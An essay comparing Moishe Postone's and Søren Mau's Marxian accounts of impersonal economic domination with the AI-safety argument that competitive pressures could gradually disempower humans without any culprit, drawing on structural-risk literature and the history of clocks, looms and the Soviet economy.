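# Impersonal domination in Postone and Mau as a model for gradual human disempowerment by AI

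## The AI argument and the question it raises

In social theory, impersonal domination is power over people that no person or group exercises. Under personal domination, an individual gives the orders, as a master does to a slave or a lord to a serf. Marxist writers have long claimed that capitalism dominates people impersonally, because workers and owners alike have to adjust to prices, wages and a pace of competition that nobody commands. Whether domination requires someone who dominates is disputed. Few people would say that the weather rules over a farmer ruined by drought, and a sceptic will ask why falling prices are any different.

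In AI safety, the field that studies how AI might cause serious harm, arguments about catastrophe usually involve either a machine with goals of its own or a person who uses a machine to do harm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make an argument that needs neither in *Position*, a conference paper that condenses their preprint of January 2025. Firms, governments and audiences could keep replacing human work with AI, each for ordinary reasons, until people no longer had much say in the economy, the state or their culture. The six authors call this gradual disempowerment. If they are right, people could end up under a power that they do not control and that nobody set out to acquire. Moishe Postone and Søren Mau, two readers of Karl Marx, have each written a book about roughly this kind of power under capitalism. Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of either theory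 with the AI argument, so a comparison has to draw on two separate literatures.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

In AI research, "alignment" normally describes a single AI system, which is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term to whole societies, and their argument consists of six claims.

1. People act on large systems such as economies and governments, and those systems shape people's lives in return. At present the systems serve human preferences fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will.
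2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human labour and thought, and this dependence pulls them towards serving people even when nobody is trying to steer. The authors call the effect of the dependence implicit alignment.
3. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both kinds of steering weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
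4. Some of these systems already reward conduct that harms people, and AI may collect such rewards more efficiently than humans do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. Drift in all of them together would leave people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and in the end perhaps unable to feed and house themselves. The authors count that as an existential catastrophe.

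Coffee is their example of how the economy comes to serve a human wish. People want coffee and pay for it, so others can profit by supplying it. The same trade can also illustrate implicit alignment. A coffee company needs pickers, drivers and baristas, so it has to offer terms that enough of them will accept. A state likewise needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who can desert, work slowly or refuse to pay.

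In the United States, pay for work makes up roughly three fifths of national income, and household spending about two thirds of output. These shares are crude measures of how far production depends on people's work and on what they buy. Cheap AI labour would push down labour's share directly. Because most households rely on wages for their spending, the consumption share would tend to fall too, unless governments taxed the gains and distributed them or owners spent them. Total output could still grow in the meantime, since firms can sell to other firms.

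That possibility motivates the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of resources and decisions shrinks, though their living standards may hold steady or even rise. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer secure what they need. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, one of the six, described how relative disempowerment might become absolute. In his scenario, goods and services get cheaper and people enjoy their luxury apartments, perhaps for a long time, while the machine economy keeps doubling. Then some basic resource, perhaps land or power, becomes scarce again, and humans have to compete for it with machines that use it more productively.

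The relative case is much more interesting for a theory of power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the scenario as a flowchart that goes directly from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. That version is about poverty, and we can understand what is wrong with it without a concept of domination. A rich population that no longer decides anything is harder to describe. Nobody in it goes hungry, so a critic has to explain what is wrong with losing the power to decide, apart from any loss of income.

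### Doing without a culprit

The argument needs no culprit partly because those who refuse to go along are replaced. Suppose the head of a freight company prefers human dispatchers and keeps them after the company's rivals have automated. Costs stay high, contracts go elsewhere, and in time either the owners find a new head or the company closes. Kulveit and colleagues expect that, at every level of decision-making, those who resist the pressure to cut people out will lose their places to those who do not. Studying the motives of whoever is in charge at the end therefore explains little about why people were cut out. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he does not especially fear a particular party taking power and keeping it. Voters may go on electing politicians who promise to keep humans in the loop, but competitive pressure will leave each government without a workable way to keep the promise.

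People may also lose power because the systems around them stop needing them. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because free and educated citizens made for better armies and richer economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. That protection ends when machines can do the producing and the fighting, even if nobody wishes the citizens ill. For what happens next, Duvenaud imagines a country in which 30 or 40 per cent of the people have a great deal of free time and energy for protest, and he expects its government to curb their freedoms rather than let the state collapse. A government that does so is to blame in the ordinary sense, however hard-pressed it may be. The argument is more convincing about how people become weak without anyone intending it than about how others then treat them.

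Pressure also passes from one system to the next. A firm that grows rich through automation can lobby for looser rules, which make it richer. A ministry that would like to protect human jobs may rely on taxes from the firms that are eliminating those jobs. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to produce more and more of the culture people read and watch, and so to shape what people want from the market and the state. Repairs to any one system may not last if pressure from the other two keeps undoing them.

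Wiblin put to Duvenaud the obvious objection that if humans own all the AIs, the profits flow back to humans, who will then be richer and in that sense more powerful than ever. Duvenaud answered that the English aristocracy held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution and could see what was coming, yet missed out on most of the new wealth. He added that kings went from absolute power to being figureheads. He admits he has no decisive argument against humans collecting some small rent forever. His examples show that people can keep legal title while losing actual control over time. But they are poor examples of power without a holder, since the aristocrats lost out to factory owners and the kings to parliaments, and they could have named the people concerned.

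### Earlier accounts of harm that nobody intends

The idea that AI could do great harm with nobody to blame was already some years old. In 2019, people usually sorted AI risks into misuse by bad people and accidents caused by faulty systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third category, "structure", meaning the incentives and surroundings that technology creates and that in turn shape it. Their example is an interpretation of the First World War that historians still dispute. On this account, Europe's railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables meant that mobilisation had to be quick and complete or not happen at all. This pushed governments that thought they were defending themselves into a wider war.

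Their category can be applied by imagining that one agent involved in a harm had behaved differently, for example that a malicious user had lost access or an engineer had been more careful. If the level of risk stays about the same, its cause is structural. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The same reasoning applies to events that look like accidents, such as a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

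The test shows when a single agent makes no difference, but not what keeps the outcome the same. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) centres on that question. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest carry on and the stray catches up, and it matters little who is at the front. Stopping one walker may be harder than persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else.

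Critch's example is a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until their network can run without human input and uses up things that humans need and machines do not, such as arable land and drinking water. In a second version, engineers are automated before managers. In a third, banks automate themselves, whereas in the first version companies bypassed them. All three versions end the same way. Critch's explanation is that competitive pressure acts as a control loop, a mechanism that keeps correcting deviations, as a thermostat does. This pressure favours faster production, however it comes about. Critch declines to call such a process an agent because doing so would confuse more than it helped.

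Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, describes it in terms closer to social theory. For Gilbert, "agent-agnostic" means that roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the outcome better than the particular people or firms that fill them. The three versions of the Production Web are invented, so they cannot establish that the outcome is robust. They do make clear that someone would have to show that rearranging the participants does not change the outcome.

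Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, the familiar scenario of a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up and reinforce each other until a modest shock causes society to collapse. The paper compares this with greenhouse gases, where individually trivial emissions add up to serious harm. Its worked example, set in 2040, combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of rights. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and trouble in the economic, political and military spheres spreads from each to the others.

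Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, places Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment in the same class. Both unfold slowly and involve feedback between systems. But Kasirzadeh's scenario includes many wrongdoers, such as cybercriminals, propagandists and makers of biological weapons, and only their combined effect has no author. It also ends in a breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that might look like success from outside, with production rising and institutions running smoothly while people count for less and less in them. Their argument is therefore closer to a theory of capitalism, since critics of capitalism have mostly had to explain a system that keeps working.

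Since then the idea of harm without a guilty party has become fairly standard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that systemic risks can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines structural risks as harms that a change in one person's behaviour, or in one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. This restates the 2019 test, and Dafoe is a co-author. The paper puts structural risks out of scope because a developer can do little about risks that call for new norms and institutions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent expects people to lose track of millions of AI agents whose joint behaviour nobody foresaw or intended.

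There is more agreement about structural risks from AI than evidence for them. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026) examined 177,000 tools that developers have built for AI agents and concluded that the structural risks of such agents were mostly theoretical and had not yet materialised. The category is also hard to delimit, because incentives play some part in almost any disaster. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* finds one version of it essentially identical to Critch's concept, and notes that its boundaries will be vague if "structural" means only that structural causes are especially important.

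The most substantial reply so far comes from sociology. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that every feedback loop in both scenarios makes matters worse. The scenarios treat people as passive, though history suggests that they would notice the decline, form opinions and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and film and television writers in the United States have already won rules on AI by striking. He also doubts that one outcome would spread across the world, because the United States, the European Union and China govern AI so differently. His paper treats Marx as part of this history of resistance, as a theorist whose diagnosis of class conflict helped to bring about movements that acted on it.

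This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is bound to happen, and Kulveit and colleagues do speak of an outcome that would be global and permanent. It is a weaker objection to the mechanism. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, roughly as we would expect if those who hold out against a cheaper method lose to those who adopt it. Where resistance did win something lasting, as the writers' did, it worked by withholding labour that employers still needed, and AI might take away that leverage.

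### Three loose words

The argument depends on a few rather loosely defined terms, including "influence". Coffee drinkers influence the coffee trade because their combined purchases affect how much farmers plant. No single coffee drinker decides that amount, and coffee drinkers don't decide it together either, since they never meet. A warning that humanity will lose influence could therefore mean that human conduct will make less difference to what happens, or that people will be less able to choose together what happens. Human conduct clearly makes a difference today, but how much people can choose together is open to doubt. Anyone who thinks they have very little of this power, as many Marxists do, will say that AI cannot take much of it from them.

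"Disempowered" is similarly ambiguous about scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies individuals in conversation with language models and describes "situational disempowerment", which it distinguishes from both simple deference to a machine and diminished agency. It contrasts this with the more permanent and structural condition that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, and suggests how the first could lead to the second. In its account, people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams produce work that no longer expresses human values, and still outcompete people who work alone, important parts of the economy will drift away from human values even though every team includes a human. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds disempowerment close to its own notion of losing control, but notes that the disempowerment literature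 does not explicitly use that frame. The two are not obviously the same, since a person can lose control of something without anything else gaining power over them, as when a driver skids on ice.

The hardest of the words is "aligned". One can compare a single AI system with what its developers and users say they wanted, but a society has nobody in that position. The claim that economies now "broadly" satisfy human preferences leaves out whose preferences these are and how much money those people have to express them. Implicit alignment raises a further difficulty, because a system can depend on human labour without serving the labourers, as the cotton plantations of the American South depended on slaves. Duvenaud credits a narrower need, for citizens who were free and educated. So it matters a great deal how a system needs people and on what terms they can refuse. Marx built much of his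 account of capitalism on that point.

### The Marxian vocabulary

A *commodity* is anything people produce to sell. In Marx's theory, its *value* is distinct from its usefulness and depends on the labour time that producers normally need to make it, so a weaver who takes twice as long as everyone else does not get twice the price. Under *wage labour*, the ability to work becomes a commodity too. Workers sell it for a set period because they are, in Marx's ironic phrase, free in a double sense. No master owns them, and they own no land, tools or workshop to support themselves with.

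*Surplus value* is what an employer gains from this purchase. In Marx's example in the first volume of *Capital* (1867), an employer making a batch of yarn spends 20 shillings on cotton, 4 on wear to the spindles and 3 on a day of the spinner's ability to work, for a total of 27. The 3 shillings buy what the spinner needs to live for a day. Six hours of spinning would add 3 shillings of value to the yarn, enough to cover the wage. But the spinner has sold a whole day, works twelve hours and adds 6 shillings, so the yarn sells for 30. The additional 3 shillings are surplus value, and on Marx's assumptions nobody has cheated, because the spinner received the full going price. Most economists today reject the theory of value behind this arithmetic, but the account of dependence that follows does not require it.

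*Capital*, in Marx's sense, is value that its owner keeps in motion to end up with more of it. The owner buys materials and labour, sells the resulting goods for more money than was spent, and begins again. A chest of coins or an idle mill is not capital, because its value is not in motion. Owners have limited freedom over how to use the surplus, because one who spends all of it on good living while rivals invest theirs in better machines will soon be selling at a loss.

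This makes the compulsion on a worker quite unlike the compulsion on a serf or a slave. A serf who worked three days a week for themselves and three in the lord's fields could see exactly how much labour went to the lord. The lord could send armed men if the serf withheld it, and slaves worked under the whip. A wage labourer can quit, and no one has the right to bring them back. But once their savings run out, they have to find another employer, because other people own nearly everything they would need to live without one. Marx argued that workers can leave any particular capitalist but cannot leave the whole class of people who buy labour without giving up their livelihood. Employers as a group also need workers. In the AI argument, employers stop needing workers, while workers depend on the market as much as before.

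Postone (1942–2018), a historian at the University of Chicago, argued in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993) that the most basic form of domination in capitalism is the rule of impersonal social forms, such as value, over everyone, including owners. People create these forms through their labour and then have to keep pace with them, as if on a treadmill. He called this abstract domination.

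In *Mute Compulsion* (2023), the Danish philosopher Mau asks how capital keeps its power over people when nobody is using violence or persuading them with ideas. The title comes from Marx's phrase for the silent force of economic relations. Mau argues that capital reshapes the material conditions people need to live, both through the relation between owners and the propertyless and through competition among producers.

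## Postone: domination by abstract social forms

Postone built his theory in opposition to a reading of Marx that he called traditional Marxism. In *The Current Crisis and the Anachronism of Value* (2017), he applies the name to any account that analyses capitalism mainly as a set of class relations, based on private property and working through the market, and that takes domination to mean the exploitation of one class by another. On such an account, labour produces the wealth of every society, but under capitalism the owners take part of what workers produce and the market hides this. In this view, the remedy is public ownership and central planning, and work inside the factories can stay much as it was.

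Postone thought that this cure would leave the most basic form of domination in place. Cassegard (2014) contrasts the traditional critique of capitalism from the standpoint of labour with Postone's critique of labour in capitalism. Traditional Marxists saw the working class as the force that would bring capitalism down, but for Postone it is "integral to capitalism", since capital cannot grow without people who sell their labour. A strike for better pay may help the strikers a great deal, but they will still have to sell their labour afterwards. Postone wanted a society that no longer depended on a class of people who did so.

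Postone also had historical reasons for rejecting traditional Marxism. The socialist states had not freed their populations, and those states had risen and declined at about the same time as the interventionist states of the West. Production relied more and more on science, which made it hard to believe that labour was the source of all wealth. Many critics of capitalism had also turned against economic growth, which traditional Marxists had mostly welcomed.

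### Labour as the social bond

People in every society work to turn materials into useful things. Postone argues that under capitalism labour also determines who gets what, as custom, kinship and rank did in other societies. A medieval lord received part of the harvest because of his rank, whereas a nurse today buys bread with the wages she earned, and neither the baker nor the farmer needs to know who she is. The nurse, the baker and the farmer all work for strangers to obtain what other strangers produce.

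Marx called these two sides of work concrete labour, meaning the particular activity of nursing or baking, and abstract labour, meaning its function as a general means of acquiring other people's products. Postone says that abstract labour "mediates" social relations, meaning that it connects people who have no other tie. In a 1995 essay that Winn excerpts in *Postone on power, structure and agency*, he adds that this arrangement hardly looks social to the people who live in it. The nurse works because she needs to eat and pay the rent, not because anyone threatens to punish her if she stays at home, so the compulsion seems to come from her own needs.

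Postone accepts that older kinds of relation survive, such as families feeding their children and governments paying pensions, but he thinks they no longer give capitalist society its basic structure. A pension, for example, comes out of taxes on wages and sales, so the pensioner depends indirectly on other people's paid work.

### Value and material wealth

The rest of the theory depends on the difference between value and material wealth. Material wealth is the goods themselves, such as cloth, steel or oil, and it grows with knowledge, organisation and favourable natural conditions as well as with labour. Value depends only on the labour time normally needed to make the goods. In Marx's example, two coats are always more material wealth than one, because they clothe two people instead of one. But if tailors learn to make a coat in less than half the time, two coats will have less value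 than one had before.

Machines therefore add to material wealth without creating new value. They only pass on the labour that went into making them. The economist Joan Robinson thought this perverse, since capital and applied science are productive, and she blamed private owners for keeping society short of them. In *Tempo, trabalho e dominação social* (2014), the Portuguese edition of his 1993 book, Postone answers that Robinson treats value as another word for wealth, which leads to the traditional Marxist conclusion that the problem with capitalism is private property. He reads Marx's claim that only labour creates value as a criticism of capitalism rather than as praise for labour, because capitalist society keeps measuring its wealth by labour time long after it has learned to produce plenty with little labour.

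### The treadmill

Marx calls this normal time socially necessary labour time and defines it by a society's usual conditions of production and average skill and effort. Postone points out that it also works as a norm, which producers have to meet because they must sell in order to live.

Marx's example is weaving, and Winn, in *Real subsumption*, quotes Postone's 2012 retelling of it. Suppose a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth an hour and an hour of normal weaving creates £10 of value, leaving aside the cost of the yarn and the loom. A yard is then worth £1. Someone introduces a loom that makes 20 yards an hour.

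| Stage | Value of a yard | Hour on the old loom (10 yards) | Hour on the new loom (20 yards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the old loom | £1 | £10 | – |
| One weaver has the new loom | £1 | £10 | £20 |
| The new loom is the norm | 50p | £5 | £10 |

The first weaver to adopt the new loom makes twice as much cloth while a yard still counts as six minutes' work, so she earns £20 an hour, or a little less if she has to lower her price to sell the extra. As her rivals buy the same loom, the time normally needed for a yard falls to three minutes and its value to 50p. An hour's weaving is then worth £10 again, although it produces twice as much cloth. Anyone still using the old loom makes the same 10 yards an hour as before but earns half as much.

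This can go on indefinitely. If a later loom makes 40 yards an hour and everyone adopts it, a yard will be worth 25p, and the machine that once brought in £20 an hour will bring in £5. Postone called this a treadmill. In a 1982 article with Brick, which Winn quotes in *The treadmill of capitalism*, he wrote that capitalism must "constantly accumulate to stand still". Each producer's attempt to get ahead raises the pace for all of them, and no single producer can slow it down. In the AI argument, the head of the freight company who keeps human dispatchers after everyone else has automated is in the same position as the weaver with the old loom.

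People can still get richer on the treadmill. The weaver's £10 now buys twice as much cloth, and more of everything if other trades have improved too. But she still has to work the full hour, at the new pace. In a village that shared its cloth, the new loom would give people a choice between twice as much cloth and half as much work. Postone and Brick argue that this choice disappears when wealth takes the form of value. If a weaver uses the better loom to stop work at noon, she earns only half a day's value.

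Postone thinks this helps to explain why generations of labour-saving machinery have reduced working time so little. English workers had to fight for the ten-hour day in the 1840s, and later generations for the eight-hour day. Since 1973, he says, working time in the United States has risen again, with some people overworked and others short of work. This account understates the long-run decline, since annual hours per worker in rich countries have fallen by more than a third since the late nineteenth century. Still, much of that reduction came through unions and legislation, which fits his view that higher productivity does not shorten the working day by itself.

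The pressure is stronger still because employers want surplus value, and gains in productivity add less and less to it. Marx's spinner worked twelve hours, of which six covered the wage. Suppose the goods workers live on come to take half as much labour to produce, and workers still consume the same amount of them. Three hours now cover the wage, and the surplus rises from six hours to nine. A second doubling of productivity adds only an hour and a half, and a third adds forty-five minutes. Employers therefore need ever larger productivity gains to get the same increase in surplus value, while the quantities of goods made and raw materials used keep multiplying. Postone traces much of the destruction of the natural environment to this mismatch.

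### Abstract time and historical time

The treadmill requires an hour of constant length, which people had little use for through most of history. Postone distinguishes concrete time, which depends on events, from abstract time, which passes at the same rate whatever happens. The time it takes to cook rice is concrete time. European hours were also concrete until the fourteenth century, because people divided daylight into twelve parts, which made an hour longer in summer than in winter.

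Postone gives several reasons to doubt that the mechanical clock caused the change to equal hours. Ancient water clocks ran at a steady rate, but their makers went to extra trouble to make them show unequal hours. Between 1088 and 1094 the Chinese official Su Sung oversaw the building of a huge astronomical clock tower that marked equal hours, but this did not change how people organised their days. When Europeans brought mechanical clocks to Japan in the sixteenth century, the Japanese fitted them with movable numerals to show the traditional hours. Japan adopted equal hours only in the last third of the nineteenth century, as part of its adjustment to the capitalist world.

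Postone suggests that in Europe the decisive change was in how people worked. In the cloth towns of the fourteenth century, merchants paid for labour by the day and sold the cloth abroad, so their profits depended partly on how much a day's labour produced. Workers whose pay had lost much of its value asked for a longer day to earn more. The merchants soon took up the question of the day's length for their own purposes, and towns began ringing work bells to mark the start and end of the day and the meal breaks. The length of the working day had previously depended on the sun. Once people were fighting over it, they needed a measure that didn't change with the seasons. Public clocks came soon after the bells, and by the end of the century the sixty-minute hour was well established in the main towns.

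Postone takes most of this history from the historians Gustav Bilfinger, Jacques Le Goff and David Landes, but the link to wage labour is his own suggestion. The order of events supports his suggestion, since the bells came before the clocks. But the merchants were identifiable people who wanted the new hours and profited from them. Postone agrees that the new time served the rising bourgeoisie, but he denies that its objectivity merely disguised their interests, because merchants and employers also had to keep to it.

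Abstract time alone would give a static picture. An hour on the new loom still lasts sixty minutes and creates £10 of value, as it did on the old one, but an hour of weaving now means 20 yards instead of 10. Postone calls this movement historical time. A clock can't measure it, because the change is in how much people have to do in each hour. Murthy (2009), in *Reconfiguring Historical Time*, describes the hour as becoming denser.

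Each kind of time reinforces the other. Because an hour of labour always creates the same value, producers can get ahead only by producing more per hour, and once enough of them do, the higher output becomes the standard for everyone. Technology, cities and family life therefore change constantly, while the need to sell one's labour remains. Postone disagreed with the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, who had contrasted rigid clock time with the movement of history as if history would help free the people oppressed by clock time. Postone argued that under capitalism history itself moves in a direction nobody has chosen, and he counted that as a form of unfreedom. This is probably the part of his theory closest to gradual disempowerment, in which society also moves in a direction nobody chose.

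### A domination with no fixed place

Postone writes that this kind of domination has "no determinate locus", meaning that nobody can point to a class, office or institution where it resides. No one decided that a yard of cloth should be worth 50p. Every weaver who bought the new loom had a good reason to buy it and helped bring the value down, but none could have stopped the fall by refusing. The norm consists only of what people do, yet each of them faces it as a fact that their wishes cannot change.

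This lets Postone answer the sceptic who sees no difference between falling prices and a drought. Human practice produces the norm, and only in societies where people live by exchanging the products of their labour. People could in principle get rid of it by organising work differently, but they couldn't get rid of a drought that way. Postone adds that the French philosopher Michel Foucault was trying to grasp this form of power with his idea of power dispersed throughout modern society, and that Marx's account has the advantage of explaining why such power drives history in a particular direction. He also applies Hegel's term "Subject" to capital, but one can accept his account of the treadmill without accepting that.

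Owners are subject to the treadmill too. A mill owner who keeps the old looms out of loyalty to the weavers will get half as much as rivals for each hour's cloth, and may eventually lose the mill. In the 1993 book, Postone says that the rule of time binds every member of capitalist society but brings material benefits to the bourgeoisie. Many Marxists think this is too lenient on owners. Domination here means power that people do not control, so someone can be under it and still do very well.

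He also believed that people who fail to understand this kind of power are likely to invent a ruler to explain it. According to the British socialist group Workers' Liberty, he saw antisemitism as a false anticapitalism that blames the system's evils on Jewish plots. In the 2017 article he makes a similar point about right-wing populists, who blame immigrants, minorities and foreign countries for a loss of work that he traces to capital's own development. So he had political as well as theoretical reasons for insisting that no group is in charge.

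### The planners and the Soviet Union

Postone treats the Soviet Union as evidence that traditional Marxists misunderstood capitalism when they took private property and the market to be its core. The Soviet state owned the factories, and planners decided most prices and quantities, yet people still worked for wages in large industrial plants under constant pressure to raise output. Traditional Marxists found this awkward and attributed it to backwardness or bad leaders. Murthy reports that Postone places the Soviet-type states and the Western welfare states in the same state-centred phase of capitalism, which lasted from about the 1930s to the 1970s.

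He reasons that a government can keep value in motion as well as a private owner can. The methods of production are also part of the problem. Marx wrote of the "real subsumption" of labour, meaning that the pursuit of surplus value eventually reshapes the work process. In the passage that Winn quotes in *Real subsumption*, Postone says that the social democrats and communists missed this and treated the industrial methods they inherited as purely technical. A planner who takes over an assembly line also takes over a way of working designed to get as much as possible out of each hour. In 1918, for example, Lenin called for Soviet industry to adopt the American engineer Frederick Taylor's system of timed and simplified tasks.

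The difficulty is that Postone's treadmill depends on competition. The weaver with the old loom earns half as much because she sells her cloth alongside people with better looms. A Soviet mill with old looms sold at prices set by planners, and its ministry usually covered any losses. Something else must have kept up the pressure, perhaps rivalry between states. In 1931 Stalin told Soviet managers that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced economies and had to catch up in ten or be crushed. Higher foreign productivity would then have put pressure on Soviet industry through the threat of military defeat. That would fit Postone's insistence that the dynamic is global, but his argument needs the pressure to come from the exchange of goods according to labour time, and military competition is a different mechanism.

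The Soviet state also had a treadmill, which counts against Postone. In 1935 the miner Alexei Stakhanov cut many times his quota of coal in one shift, and the authorities made him a national hero. The next year they raised output norms across much of industry, so workers had to produce more to earn the same pay. This closely resembles what happened to the weavers, except that here we can identify who raised the norm. Soviet workers may also have been under abstract domination, but much of the domination they faced was the ordinary, personal kind.

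### Whether the theory meets the facts

A reviewer for the British journal *Aufheben* complains in *Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination* (2007) that Postone's book claims to explain the Soviet Union and late twentieth-century capitalism but offers no concrete analysis of either. The reviewer sees the book as a fragile structure of words and interpretations of words that borrows its authority from Marx. The complaint is largely fair, although the chapter on clocks does contain concrete analysis of the fourteenth century.

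Postone's later writing begins to answer this question. In the 2017 article he describes a pattern shared by many countries. Thomas Piketty and other economists have shown that inequality was high at the start of the twentieth century, fell sharply around the middle and rose again from the early 1970s. Economic growth in the advanced capitalist countries more than doubled in the middle decades and then slowed. American wages rose after the war but have stagnated since 1973, and manufacturing has kept about the same share of national output as in 1965 with far fewer jobs. Postone argues that local causes cannot explain changes on this scale, and that the communist and newly independent countries went through variations of the same changes.

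In a 2006 passage that Winn also quotes, Postone applies the argument to party politics. Governments throughout the West expanded their welfare states in the 1950s and 1960s and cut them back in later decades, whichever party was in office. Postone concludes that politics alone cannot explain either change, and that the movement of capital limits what democracies can decide. Neither writer makes the connection, but Postone's argument has the same form as Critch's idea of an agent-agnostic process, which Critch illustrates with hypothetical companies rather than historical cases.

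That record is more mixed than he allows. Public social spending in the rich countries takes up a larger share of national income now than in 1980, partly because populations have aged. The share of income going to the richest has grown far more in the United States and Britain than in France or Japan, so national policy seems to matter a good deal. China's growth sped up after the 1970s, when the shared pattern would lead us to expect a slowdown. Postone would call these different versions of one development, but he doesn't say how different they would have to be for him to give up the idea.

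Even where countries did move together, value need not be the reason. Piketty attributes much of the mid-century fall in inequality to the two world wars, the Depression and the heavy taxes that came with them, which affected many countries at once. The treadmill operates constantly, so it can't explain why the turn came in the 1970s rather than the 1950s. Postone does propose that the post-war boom ended because capital was having trouble producing enough surplus value, but he calls this "no more than a suggestion". The shared pattern is good evidence that something constrained governments of every kind, but much weaker evidence for Postone's account of that constraint.

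In his 1993 book, Postone says that a full account would have to show how people who act on prices and wages keep recreating the structure that constrains them, even though they have no notion of value. He says he cannot go into this there.

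## Mau: the mute compulsion of economic relations

Mau begins near a question Postone left open, which is how people keep recreating an economic order that constrains them. *Mute Compulsion* (Mau 2019), the dissertation that became his book, lists reasons why capitalism might have been in trouble a decade after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments had rescued the financial system at public expense and then cut their spending. In a 2013 worldwide poll, only 13 per cent of employees said they liked their jobs. In 2017, more than half of Europeans aged 18 to 34 said in another survey that they were ready to join a large-scale uprising against their government. Yet capitalism persisted. China and the former socialist countries had joined the world market, and in the older capitalist countries more of ordinary life depended on buying and selling than before.

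Capitalism's survival was a puzzle long before 2008. Mau (2021), in *‘The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations’*, recalls that socialists around 1900 were certain capitalism would soon collapse. By the late 1930s it had survived a long depression, a world war, revolutions in Russia and Germany, and the Great Depression. He concludes that it is fairly easy to point out capitalism's contradictions and harder to explain why it hasn't already collapsed.

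### A third form of power

Marxists have usually explained capitalism's persistence by violence, ideology or both. Before the First World War, they mostly pointed to the state's capacity for physical force. After some workers had supported fascism, the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich argued in 1934 that ideology must be the stronger weapon, because hardship alone would have brought workers and peasants to power instead of Hitler. The French philosopher Louis Althusser later sorted the state's institutions into those that rely mainly on repression and those that rely mainly on ideology.

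Mau accepts that capitalism needs both violence and ideology, but he thinks it also relies on a third form of power, which he calls economic power or mute compulsion. He defines power as an ability to make people do certain things, such as selling their labour. Violence draws on the capacity to cause pain and death, and ideology on the capacity to affect how people understand the world, including what they think is fair or inevitable. Both act directly on the person, through the body or the mind, while economic power acts on the person's surroundings. It draws on the capacity to reorganise the material conditions of the activities that keep a society going, from growing food to raising children.

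Marvin (2023) gives an example in *Mute Compulsion*, a review for a British socialist website. After a row with a line manager, Marvin furiously decided to quit, but thought for a minute and never typed "I quit" into Microsoft Teams. Marvin mentions no threat and no change of heart about the manager. Presumably Marvin stayed because the job paid for necessities.

Marx's phrase comes from the last part of the first volume of *Capital*, where he describes how English landowners and the state drove peasants off the land and had vagrants whipped and branded. Once the peasants had lost the land, he writes, employers could generally rely on workers' dependence, and direct force became exceptional. Mau therefore separates the power that created capitalism from the power that keeps it going, and his theory concerns only the latter.

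*Abstract Models, Concrete Frictions*, a 2024 review in Spectre, traces the idea to Joseph Townsend, an eighteenth-century English clergyman and physician. Townsend thought that laws forcing the poor to work brought "much trouble, violence and noise", whereas hunger pressed on them silently and constantly, and he recommended relying on hunger instead. According to Mau, the insight captivated Marx, who repeatedly copied the passage into his notebooks.

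Heinrich recalls in *Michael Heinrich on Mute Compulsion*, his foreword to Mau's book, that he had often quoted Marx's phrase and thought two or three sentences were enough to explain it. Mau's main addition to Townsend's observation is an account of the mechanisms, which he divides into two kinds of social relation and several processes that those relations set in motion.

### Vertical relations: access to the means of life

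In Mau's view, economic power is possible because of how human bodies work. People need tools about as much as they need lungs, because they can't live by their hands and teeth alone. But other people can own the tools they need, which isn't true of their lungs.

Earlier ruling classes relied much less on mute compulsion and more on force, as lords did with serfs. Wage workers have to keep the wage relationship going themselves by repeatedly finding a buyer for their labour, and Marx described them as "compelled to sell themselves voluntarily".

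Mau argues against the economist Milton Friedman, who claimed that markets coordinate people without coercion. Friedman reasoned that a household can always produce for itself, so it will trade only if it gains by trading. But very few households today could produce what they live on. Friedman is still right that both sides gain, since someone without land is usually better off with a job than without one. But the gain doesn't show that nobody is compelled, because its size depends on how bad the alternative is.

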